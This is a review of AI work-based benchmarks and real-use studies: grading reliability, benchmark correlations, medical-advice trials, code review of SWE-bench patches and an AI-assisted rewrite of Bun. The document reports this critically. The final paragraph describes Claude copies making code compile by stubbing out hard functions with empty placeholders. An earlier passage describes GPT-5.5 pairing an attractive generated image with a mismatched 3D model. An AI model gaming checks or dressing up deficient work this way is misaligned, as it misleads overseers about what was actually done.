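To test how much the full instructions help, OpenAI shortened GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. However, experts judged 89% of the original requests to be about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. Many professionals do get good instructions, at least from colleagues who have already done the hard work of defining the task.

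The input files are also tidier than those at work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the files that the task needs and little else. If the tax client's case were a GDPval task, the old returns with the home-office depreciation would presumably be in the folder, and the model would only have to read them. APEX-Agents is messier, with duplicate files and half-finished projects that have nothing to do with the task. Brand and Burnham think this probably helps with realism, but can't say how closely it resembles a real company's files. All three benchmarks leave out the wider business, including company policies that a worker would have to respect, so they miss most of the organisational difficulty of a job.

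More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the live web, which causes other problems. Links in two of the public tasks had stopped working by February. About 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One is to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is presumably easier once the half-year is over. A later model may therefore score a few points higher without being any better at analysis.

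The review's other main concern is that graders may not judge work as a client would. A client paying for a report has reasons to check whether its figures are right and whether she can use it, while a grader paid to compare two reports may choose the better-looking one. The Remote Labor Index tells its evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would, but neither benchmark explains how it gets graders to take that view seriously. Brand and Burnham also worry that people paid $41 for an old project may not have taken much care when supplying it as a task. They do not know what OpenAI or Mercor paid.

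They still expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. They think high scores would mean that professionals hand over more separate tasks to AI and spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do, but not that AI could take over whole jobs.

The second half of this conclusion is well supported. Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who reported spending only 47% of their working time on core activities such as research, analysis and drafting. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, and GDPval excludes communication between people and work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. A model with perfect scores could still fail at all of these. The expectation that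 scores will track usefulness is more an informed judgement, because the review has no data on what happened when people used the models at work.

### What a tie with an expert shows

GDPval's headline score counts both wins and ties, so a model that is as good as the experts would score above 50%. If they tied in 14% of comparisons, each would win 43% and the model would score 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, so it was still behind the experts. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, so it won more than twice as often as it lost. This is strong evidence that it can produce good documents from complete instructions.

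The graders' opinions were fairly noisy, however. Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% agreement between two graders of the same product, compared with 50% for coin tosses. They counted it as half agreement when one grader picked a winner and the other called a tie. When other experts re-rated GPT-5 products that had lost, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. Averaging over many comparisons removes much of this noise from the overall score, but it can't remove a preference that the graders share.

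Appearance may be one such preference. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the original tests and did especially well on layout and formatting. GPT-5, which was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly, had a win rate of only 39%. The employment lawyer might reasonably prefer the plainer document with fewer mistakes. Graders could also sometimes guess which model had produced a document, since Grok occasionally mentioned its name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

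A high rate of ties can also hide serious errors. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing products as unfit for use, including about 3% that would be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, then nearly one in five of all its products was unusable and about one in 55 was catastrophic. Nobody rated the experts' products on the same scale, so it is unclear how much worse this is than human work. Each comparison also uses one expert's product, which may not have had the second reading a firm would give it before sending it to a client.

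To estimate how much time a model saves once checking is included, Patwardhan and colleagues consider someone who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time she needs to review its product, *H* is the time she would need without it, and *w* is the model's win rate, which stands in for the chance that its work is good enough. On the public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time was about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. If *w* rose to 74% and nothing else changed, the expected time would fall to about 219 minutes, a saving of nearly half.

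These savings are rough estimates. An expert might correct a flawed draft instead of starting again, which would save more time. The formula also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that she fails to notice, and in law or medicine one such mistake could outweigh many saved hours.

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a model's work passed, but this is weak evidence that they are more reliable graders, because almost every deliverable failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Many of the early failures, such as empty files, were presumably easy to spot. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work improves, and suggest that more experienced evaluators and more time could help. At first, evaluators had at most 20 minutes for each decision, on projects that had often taken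 days.

### Checklists, AI judges and scripts

A checklist makes grading cheaper and more consistent, and it can work well when the answer is a fact or a number. Vidgen and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash's marks with human marks on 747 criteria, and they agreed 98.5% of the time. Gemini wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that an answer had met. A task counts as passed only if every criterion is marked as met, so if these errors were independent, a correct answer with four criteria would fail about 7% of the time. The real figure is probably lower for clear answers, since Gemini accepted all 480 reference answers written by the experts.

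Gemini 3 Flash was also the top-scoring model, so it graded its own answers. Vidgen and colleagues found that it had wrongly passed itself on only one of 84 criteria, about the same rate as for other models. This is reassuring, but 84 criteria are too few to rule out a small bias, which matters because the model led GPT-5.2 by only one percentage point.

The larger weakness is that an AI judge checks only what is on the list. An answer can meet all four criteria and also contain a false statement about the client that none of them covers. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for the Remote Labor Index but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

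An AI judge without a checklist can do much worse. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. After it was adjusted to match human decisions on earlier models, it passed about 3% of those models' projects. But it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that people accepted, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model that didn't match it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect its geometry, the kind of work current agents do badly.

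The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Such a judge can therefore help track which models are improving, but a firm that wants to know how often it will have to redo the work needs human graders. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval, which is based on GPT-5, agrees with experts 66% of the time overall, but less often when it grades strong OpenAI models.

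Scoring by script doesn't depend on a judge's taste and is much less affected by good formatting, but it narrows the choice of tasks. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no script could determine whether the game is good. They accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the maps and characters with the original. People are paid for both kinds of work, but reproducing a game leaves out the decisions about what to make. The newer version of Agents' Last Exam has only two legal tasks among its 122, and one of those is calculating fees from a billing register, so the employment lawyer could learn very little from its overall score.

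### Who benefits from the results

Most of the organisations behind these benchmarks have a commercial interest in them. OpenAI sells the models that GDPval tests and gains from high scores, although its own paper put a rival's model first. Mercor can gain from low scores, because a benchmark on which models fail at banking and law helps to advertise the need for the training data it sells from bankers and lawyers. Scale AI, which co-produces the Remote Labor Index, also sells data, as does Snorkel AI, which helps to fund Agents' Last Exam and publishes a leaderboard for it.

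A test maker's interests don't make its scores wrong, and people who recruit professionals are well placed to find realistic tasks. But those interests can affect choices that look technical, such as how hard to make the tasks or whether to award partial credit. Outsiders can examine these choices best when the tasks are public. Mercor has released all 480 of its tasks with their checklists, OpenAI has released 220, and the Berkeley team has released about 150. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have released only ten of their 240 projects, to keep the rest out of training data. This makes it harder for developers to inflate their scores by training on the test, but buyers have to trust the two organizations about what the other 230 projects contain.

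## Do exam scores predict scores on work-based tests?

Work-based benchmarks are expensive to build and run. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that expert reviews of GDPval's tasks alone cost more than $500,000. At a budget of $150 per project, running Claude Fable 5 on all 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index could cost $36,000. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a GPQA question at about one cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 198 diamond questions would cost less than $2. If exam scores predict work-based scores closely enough, the employment lawyer can use the exam instead of the work-based test.

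### What a general factor is

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and suggested that a single "general intelligence" lay behind it. The pattern is even stronger in AI models. Epoch AI compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks from the same field (0.79).

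A *general factor* is a single score for each model that reproduces as much as possible of its results on all the tests. Its strength depends on how closely the tests agree. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the best single score captures this share of the differences between models:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

For 12 unrelated tests, *r* is 0 and the share is one twelfth, or about 8%. The share rises to 54% if every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and to 100% if every pair correlates perfectly.

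One factor usually captures 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Estimates for models tend to be higher. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor captured 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Other researchers have found three or eight factors, partly because they use different rules for deciding when a factor is large enough to count.

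The general factor is a statistical summary of how test scores correlate and doesn't explain why they do. Krakauer stresses this distinction, which psychologists have debated for a century. A strong general factor could reflect one underlying ability or many separate abilities that happen to improve together.

### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) is the most detailed test of whether work-based benchmarks fit this pattern. Zhu copied Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard on July 6, 2026, when it listed 548 model configurations, each being one model at one setting, such as a particular level of reasoning effort. After dropping those with too few scores, Zhu had 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. The main tests use the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

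Four of the benchmarks are work-based: GDPval, the customer-service test τ²-Bench, its banking successor τ³-Banking, and Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The other eight include GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, and tests of scientific programming, physics and reading long documents. Artificial Analysis ran every test itself in the same set-up, so differences in prompts and settings matter less here.

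Every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The work-based tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. With *k* = 12 and *r* = 0.79, the formula above gives 81% as the share of variation captured by the best single score. The actual share was 79.4%.

Zhu's main figure for the general factor, 74.5%, comes from a slightly different calculation. It leaves out variation specific to a single test and divides the rest among three factors. Their sizes were 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor's share is 7.79/10.45. The share depends on the number of factors chosen, and with only one it would be 100% by definition.

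If work-based tests measured a separate ability, models that were unusually good at GDPval for their general level should also be unusually good at the banking and command-line tests, and the four work-based tests would form a second factor. Zhu checked for one by comparing the real scores with tables of random numbers of the same size. A factor counted only if it captured more variation than the matching factor in 95% of the random tables. Of the 12 units of variation in total, the first factor captured 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79. The second captured 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the work-based tests did not form a factor of their own.

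With only 96 configurations, this check could easily miss a modest second factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway and adjusted the scores for release date, all four work-based tests grouped together. But the group also included AA-Omniscience, a factual-knowledge quiz that penalises wrong answers. This quiz was more closely tied to the group than either customer-service test was, so the group is hard to interpret as a "work" factor.

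### Predicting a hidden score

Zhu then hid each of the four work-based benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups and predicted each group with a formula fitted to the other four, so that no formula was tested on the models used to fit it. The table averages the results for the four work-based benchmarks, using the most accurate of four statistical methods in each row. The typical error is in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark's scores.

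| Information used | Variation explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% | 0.43 |

A simple average explains about 77% of the variation in work-based scores, which is high for such a crude measure, but the remaining error is larger than that percentage suggests. If models' scores on a work-based test have a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions from the average will typically be wrong by about seven points. The average can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one, but it often can't show which of two strong models is better.

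Some of the predictions were far off. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led both Vals AI's GPQA Diamond table and Scale AI's results for Humanity's Last Exam, was among the models that fell furthest short of their predicted GDPval scores. Grok 4.3 with its reasoning switched off beat its prediction by more than a standard deviation. A buyer who relied on exam rankings would have overrated Gemini's ability to produce office documents and underrated Grok's, at least as GDPval measures it.

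The three-factor model did slightly better than the simple average, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain appeared with two linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With two tree-based methods, which sort models into groups with similar scores and predict from each group's average, the three factors did worse than the simple average on all four work-based tests. The squared error rose by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other.

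The linear result deserves more weight, since the tree-based methods were less accurate and 96 configurations are few to train them on. But Zhu's plan had not specified which method's result would count. The richer model also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four work-based ones. So the gain suggests that a single number leaves out some information about models in general, but it doesn't suggest that the missing information is specific to work.

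The study's main limitation is that its predictors included other work-based tests. The eleven predictors for GDPval included the banking, customer-service and command-line tests. The predictors for Terminal-Bench v2.1 included Terminal-Bench Hard, a close relative that Zhu classes as scientific coding. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four work-based tests at once would have been a stricter test. Without it, the 77% doesn't measure how well exams alone predict work-based scores. The strong correlations between the two kinds of test suggest that exams would do fairly well, but the study gives no figure.

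The results also show the order and spacing of models, not how much work they can do. Zhu rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread before the analysis, so two tests could correlate perfectly even if the best model passed 95% of one and 5% of the other. A high correlation between Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that a model with a good exam score could complete most freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index was not among the twelve benchmarks, and Zhu dropped APEX-Agents because only 26 configurations had a score.

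### Why release dates inflate correlations

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate if the sample covers several years. Suppose that average scores on a law exam and on a contract-drafting test both rise by 10 points a year. Within any one year, models' scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Across four years of models, the scores will correlate at 0.83, because the newest models beat the oldest on both tests. Yet the exam would not help a lawyer choose among this year's models.

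A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests agree when a third variable, here release date, is held fixed. If the two tests correlate at 0.8 and each correlates at 0.7 with release date, the partial correlation is

(0.8 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.31 / 0.51 ≈ 0.61.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one test that the other accounts for, which here falls from 64% to 37%. If each test correlated at 0.9 with release date instead, the partial correlation would be about −0.05, leaving almost no relationship between the tests.

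The figures of 0.8 and 0.7 are close to the real ones. The average correlation in Zhu's sample was 0.79, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. A straight line gave an R² of 0.477, equivalent to a correlation of 0.69, and an S-shaped curve gave an R² of 0.505. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), another paper by Zhu, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and a different measure of capability across 757 models. It acknowledges that almost any competent measure would pass such a check, so such agreement is weak evidence that a new benchmark is valid.

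After Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted in the plan a drop of at least 15 percentage points, and reported the actual 14.9 as a failed prediction. The 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33, and this uncertainty matters more than the near miss. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Krakauer adjusted the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks in a similar way, and the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, with all ten pairs of tests still positively correlated. Release dates therefore explain only part of the general factor.

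Model size can distort correlations in a similar way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed results on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from a public leaderboard of open models. One factor captured 72% of the shared variation, and models' scores on it rose with their size. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores on each set, the average correlation between sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu adapted this approach by using release date instead of size, because developers rarely publish the size of leading models.

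Kearns also proposed a "structured capabilities" model, in which an AI model's size affects a few underlying abilities, and these produce its scores along an S-shaped curve. It replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, which captured 41% and 36% of the shared variation. However, a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, so the split seems to come from the curve rather than from accounting for size. The new model predicted scores on unseen tests somewhat better than an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

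Holding release date fixed isn't always the right choice, because newer models are better for real reasons, such as better data and training methods. A firm deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model can use the whole correlation, but a firm choosing between two models released this autumn can use only the part that remains after adjusting for release date.

### Predicting from short questions alone

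Some studies come closer to the test that Zhu left out. Song and colleagues tried to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, three about software and one, GAIA, for general assistants. From nearly 60,000 short items in 19 cheaper benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, they selected a small set whose results best matched the agent scores. They then predicted the agent scores of each of 14 models with a formula based on other models. The average error was under four percentage points, and the predictions ranked about 85% of model pairs correctly.

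This is good evidence that short, self-contained questions can predict how well a model handles long software tasks. But Song and colleagues chose the questions for their predictive power, so an ordinary exam score may predict less well. Their pool also included coding, debugging and tool-calling exercises, which are much closer to software work than a knowledge exam is to a lawyer's work.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used whole benchmarks instead. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They could predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points from five tests: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, a set of programming contests and a set of visual puzzles. None of the five is a work-based test, but the predicted scores included many from agent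 benchmarks.

The median error was about four points, so half of the predictions were further off. Such predictions are too rough to distinguish Claude Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra on the newer version of Agents' Last Exam. The median also covers many kinds of benchmark, and exam scores may predict scores on other exams better than scores on work-based tests.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on GPQA, an exam, and SWE-bench, a software test, across 34 leading models. GPQA scores thus account for about 52% of the variation in SWE-bench scores. This figure is not adjusted for release dates. If each test also had a correlation of 0.7 with release date, the partial correlation would be 0.45, and the share would fall to about 20%.

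*APTBench* (2025), however, reports that scores on general benchmarks, such as MMLU and two sets of mathematics problems, correlate weakly and mostly negatively with scores on agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The paper concludes that agent tasks require distinct skills. The correlations may be weak partly because MMLU scores were bunched near the top by then.

In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025), of the software company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 model configurations on routine office chores, such as extracting figures from spreadsheets and querying databases. Roig concludes that traditional rankings are poor predictors of performance on these chores. Newer Llama and Qwen models sometimes did no better than older ones with lower exam scores. All but one of the configurations were open models that the company ran on its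 own servers, and most were small. The result is a useful warning for firms that run such models themselves, but weak evidence about the leading commercial ones.

### General exams and occupation-level tests

Wan and colleagues asked whether a cheap test written for a particular occupation predicts work-based scores better than a general benchmark does. Their test suite, EconEvals, covers 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, with 50 requests for each. GPT-5 mini wrote the requests by playing a worker who shares a prompt that saved time on a task from the O\*NET database. GPT-5.2 then checked that each prompt was realistic and contained everything needed to answer it. The suite cost less than $1,000 to produce.

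Ten models answered the requests, and another model judged whether each answer was better or worse than one from OpenAI's o3-mini. Wan and colleagues compared the models' ranking in each occupation with their ranking on GDPval's tasks for the same occupation. The average rank correlation was 0.67. In most comparisons, the occupation-level tests predicted GDPval at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, and seven of nine comparisons were statistically significant.

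With only ten models, a single correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces the noise from individual tasks, but the same ten models appear in every occupation. They include o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none is from 2026. The requests are also text-only, unlike many GDPval tasks.

The advantage over general benchmarks may have little to do with the occupation. When Wan and colleagues built similar tests for 40 narrower work activities, such as maintaining medical records, models ranked in much the same order from one activity to another. The advantage may instead come from the requests, which differ from exam questions because they resemble what workers ask for and require a written answer. A more informative check would be whether the lawyers' test predicts the legal part of GDPval better than the nurses' test does. If it didn't,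 the employment lawyer could use a realistic writing test on any subject.

### Zhu's two tests for a new benchmark

Zhu proposes that anyone who publishes a benchmark should check whether it adds something to the existing ones. The protocol needs only scores and release dates, which leaderboards already publish, and has two steps:

1. *The structural test.* Remove the trend over time from every benchmark, including the new one. Run a factor analysis on what remains, allowing the factors to correlate, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
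2. *The predictive test.* Hide the new benchmark and predict its scores in two ways, from the average of the other benchmarks and from several factors based on them. Recalculate the factors each time without the models whose scores are to be predicted. Check whether the several factors predict better than the average, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. Use a linear method and report tree-based results beside it.

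In Zhu's interpretation, a benchmark that passes both tests measures something new. One that passes only the predictive test shares more with the existing benchmarks than a single average can capture, but does not form its own factor. The work-based tests on the leaderboard pass only the predictive test. A benchmark that fails both measures only the general progress of AI, which existing benchmarks already measure.

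The last conclusion does not always follow. A factor consists of variation that several tests share, so a single benchmark of a new skill cannot form one. It would probably fail the predictive test too, because no combination of existing scores would predict it. For example, a benchmark of client interviews would fail both tests if models' scores on it were unrelated to their scores elsewhere, even though it would then be the most informative benchmark on the leaderboard. Zhu partly anticipates this and says that a benchmark for an ability that no other test covers needs an external criterion, such as results from real work.

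A builder can guard against this mistake by also reporting how well the average predicts the new benchmark. If the average explains 95% of the variation, the benchmark adds little. If it explains 10%, the benchmark may be measuring something new, or its scores may be mostly noise. Retesting the same models would help show which.

### One index or separate columns?

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both combine many benchmarks into one index, and some evidence supports this approach. In Zhu's data, an average predicted most of the variation in work-based scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models from many benchmarks on a single scale, finds that a model's position on that scale predicts its individual scores well. An index also averages out faulty questions and lucky runs, and makes it harder for a seller to advertise only the tests on which its model did best.

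The same paper accepts that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do, since one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, for example, finds a smaller second dimension beyond the general factor, though it is only borderline significant. Models at one end are relatively good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer or working in a simulated office, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this dimension were all Claude models. A buyer who wants a model for office work and has no use for advanced mathematics would not see this difference in a single index.

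Scores on different agent benchmarks are not always closely correlated either. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 across six of them, so a single "work" column could hide as much as a single index does. Zhu favours publishing an index along with the separate columns. Zeng and Papailiopoulos can predict most columns from a few others, but they do not recommend dropping the rest, because running a benchmark can show where a model fails and whether it has seen the test data before, which a predicted score can't.

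Narrow columns are less precise, however, because they contain fewer tasks. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, and a success rate of 50% on 30 tasks has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points. The 220 public tasks that Artificial Analysis uses average only five per occupation. A separate column for lawyers would be more relevant to the employment lawyer than an overall index, but far too noisy to separate similar models. An overall index is good enough to rule out models that are well behind. To choose among the rest, she needs a test that is close to her work and large enough to show a difference between them.

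How long exam scores will keep predicting work-based scores depends on why the two rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and developers raise all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI regards the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the skills are separate, a developer that trained only for exams could raise its exam scores without raising its work-based scores, and buyers could not foresee this from a correlation based on earlier models.

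## Do high scores carry over to real use?

A correlation between two benchmarks can't show that either of them matters outside testing. To find that out, researchers have to measure what happens when people use the models, or ask the people who would normally judge such work to assess what the models produce. These studies are slow and expensive, and the models tested have often since been replaced by better ones.

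### Patients who ask a model for advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a set of symptoms as though they were the patient, chose the health service they needed on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors drafted the ten scenarios and agreed on the right service for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

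One group of participants consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

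| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with access to a model that could name a relevant condition 95% of the time chose the right service about as often as the control group. They did worse at naming conditions, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of getting one right.

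The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario, partly because users left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

The larger loss came after a model had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In users' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

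Bean and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, but this finding is less certain because some topics had only six or ten questions. The simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real users. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right service either every time or never, whereas real users varied. This is a problem for benchmarks that rely on simulated users, such as τ²-bench.

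The participants weren't ill and earned only £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. The study also tested old models and none of the reasoning models released since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using them would also do better. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, could plausibly avoid some of the failures.

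Doctors also have trouble using AI effectively. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported faults from 12 open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it has fixed the fault. In a real project, a maintainer makes that judgement, and that person is responsible for the code and may have to work with the change for years.

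METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI-written changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR published the results in March 2026, but the newest of these models is from 2025.

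Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

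Some rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the bug, even though they passed the tests. Better instructions could probably prevent many of the style problems. The functional failures are stronger evidence against the benchmark, because its tests were supposed to catch them.

The models had one attempt, while the human changes had usually gone through rounds of comments before the projects accepted them. METR also made acceptance easier for the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real project would often require. The result shows that a score of 60% does not mean a project could accept 60% of the model's changes as they stand. METR stresses that the models might do much better with feedback, so the result does not show that they are incapable of writing acceptable code.

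Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a project's developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. METR checked for this by having maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 faults. The maintainers found valid changes for only one of the 27 faults, so overly strict tests are unlikely to cancel out the gap.

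### Do developers work faster?

A change that fails review may still save time if a developer can fix it quickly. METR tested this directly in a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

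Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised METR, partly because the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help. The later finding about maintainers makes the result a little less surprising, since developers who know a project well would want code that meets its standards.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in its February update that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

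METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

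METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's view that the missing tasks were those AI would have helped with most.

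The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it can't tell from its data by how much. Both trials predate models such as Claude Fable 5.

### Two very large rewrites

The strongest evidence that high coding scores do carry over comes from projects far bigger than any task in METR's trials. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors automatically. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

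Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the corrections. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and every failing test. Sumner watched for problems and changed the instructions when he found one. At one point, the copies made code compile by replacing the difficult functions with empty placeholders.

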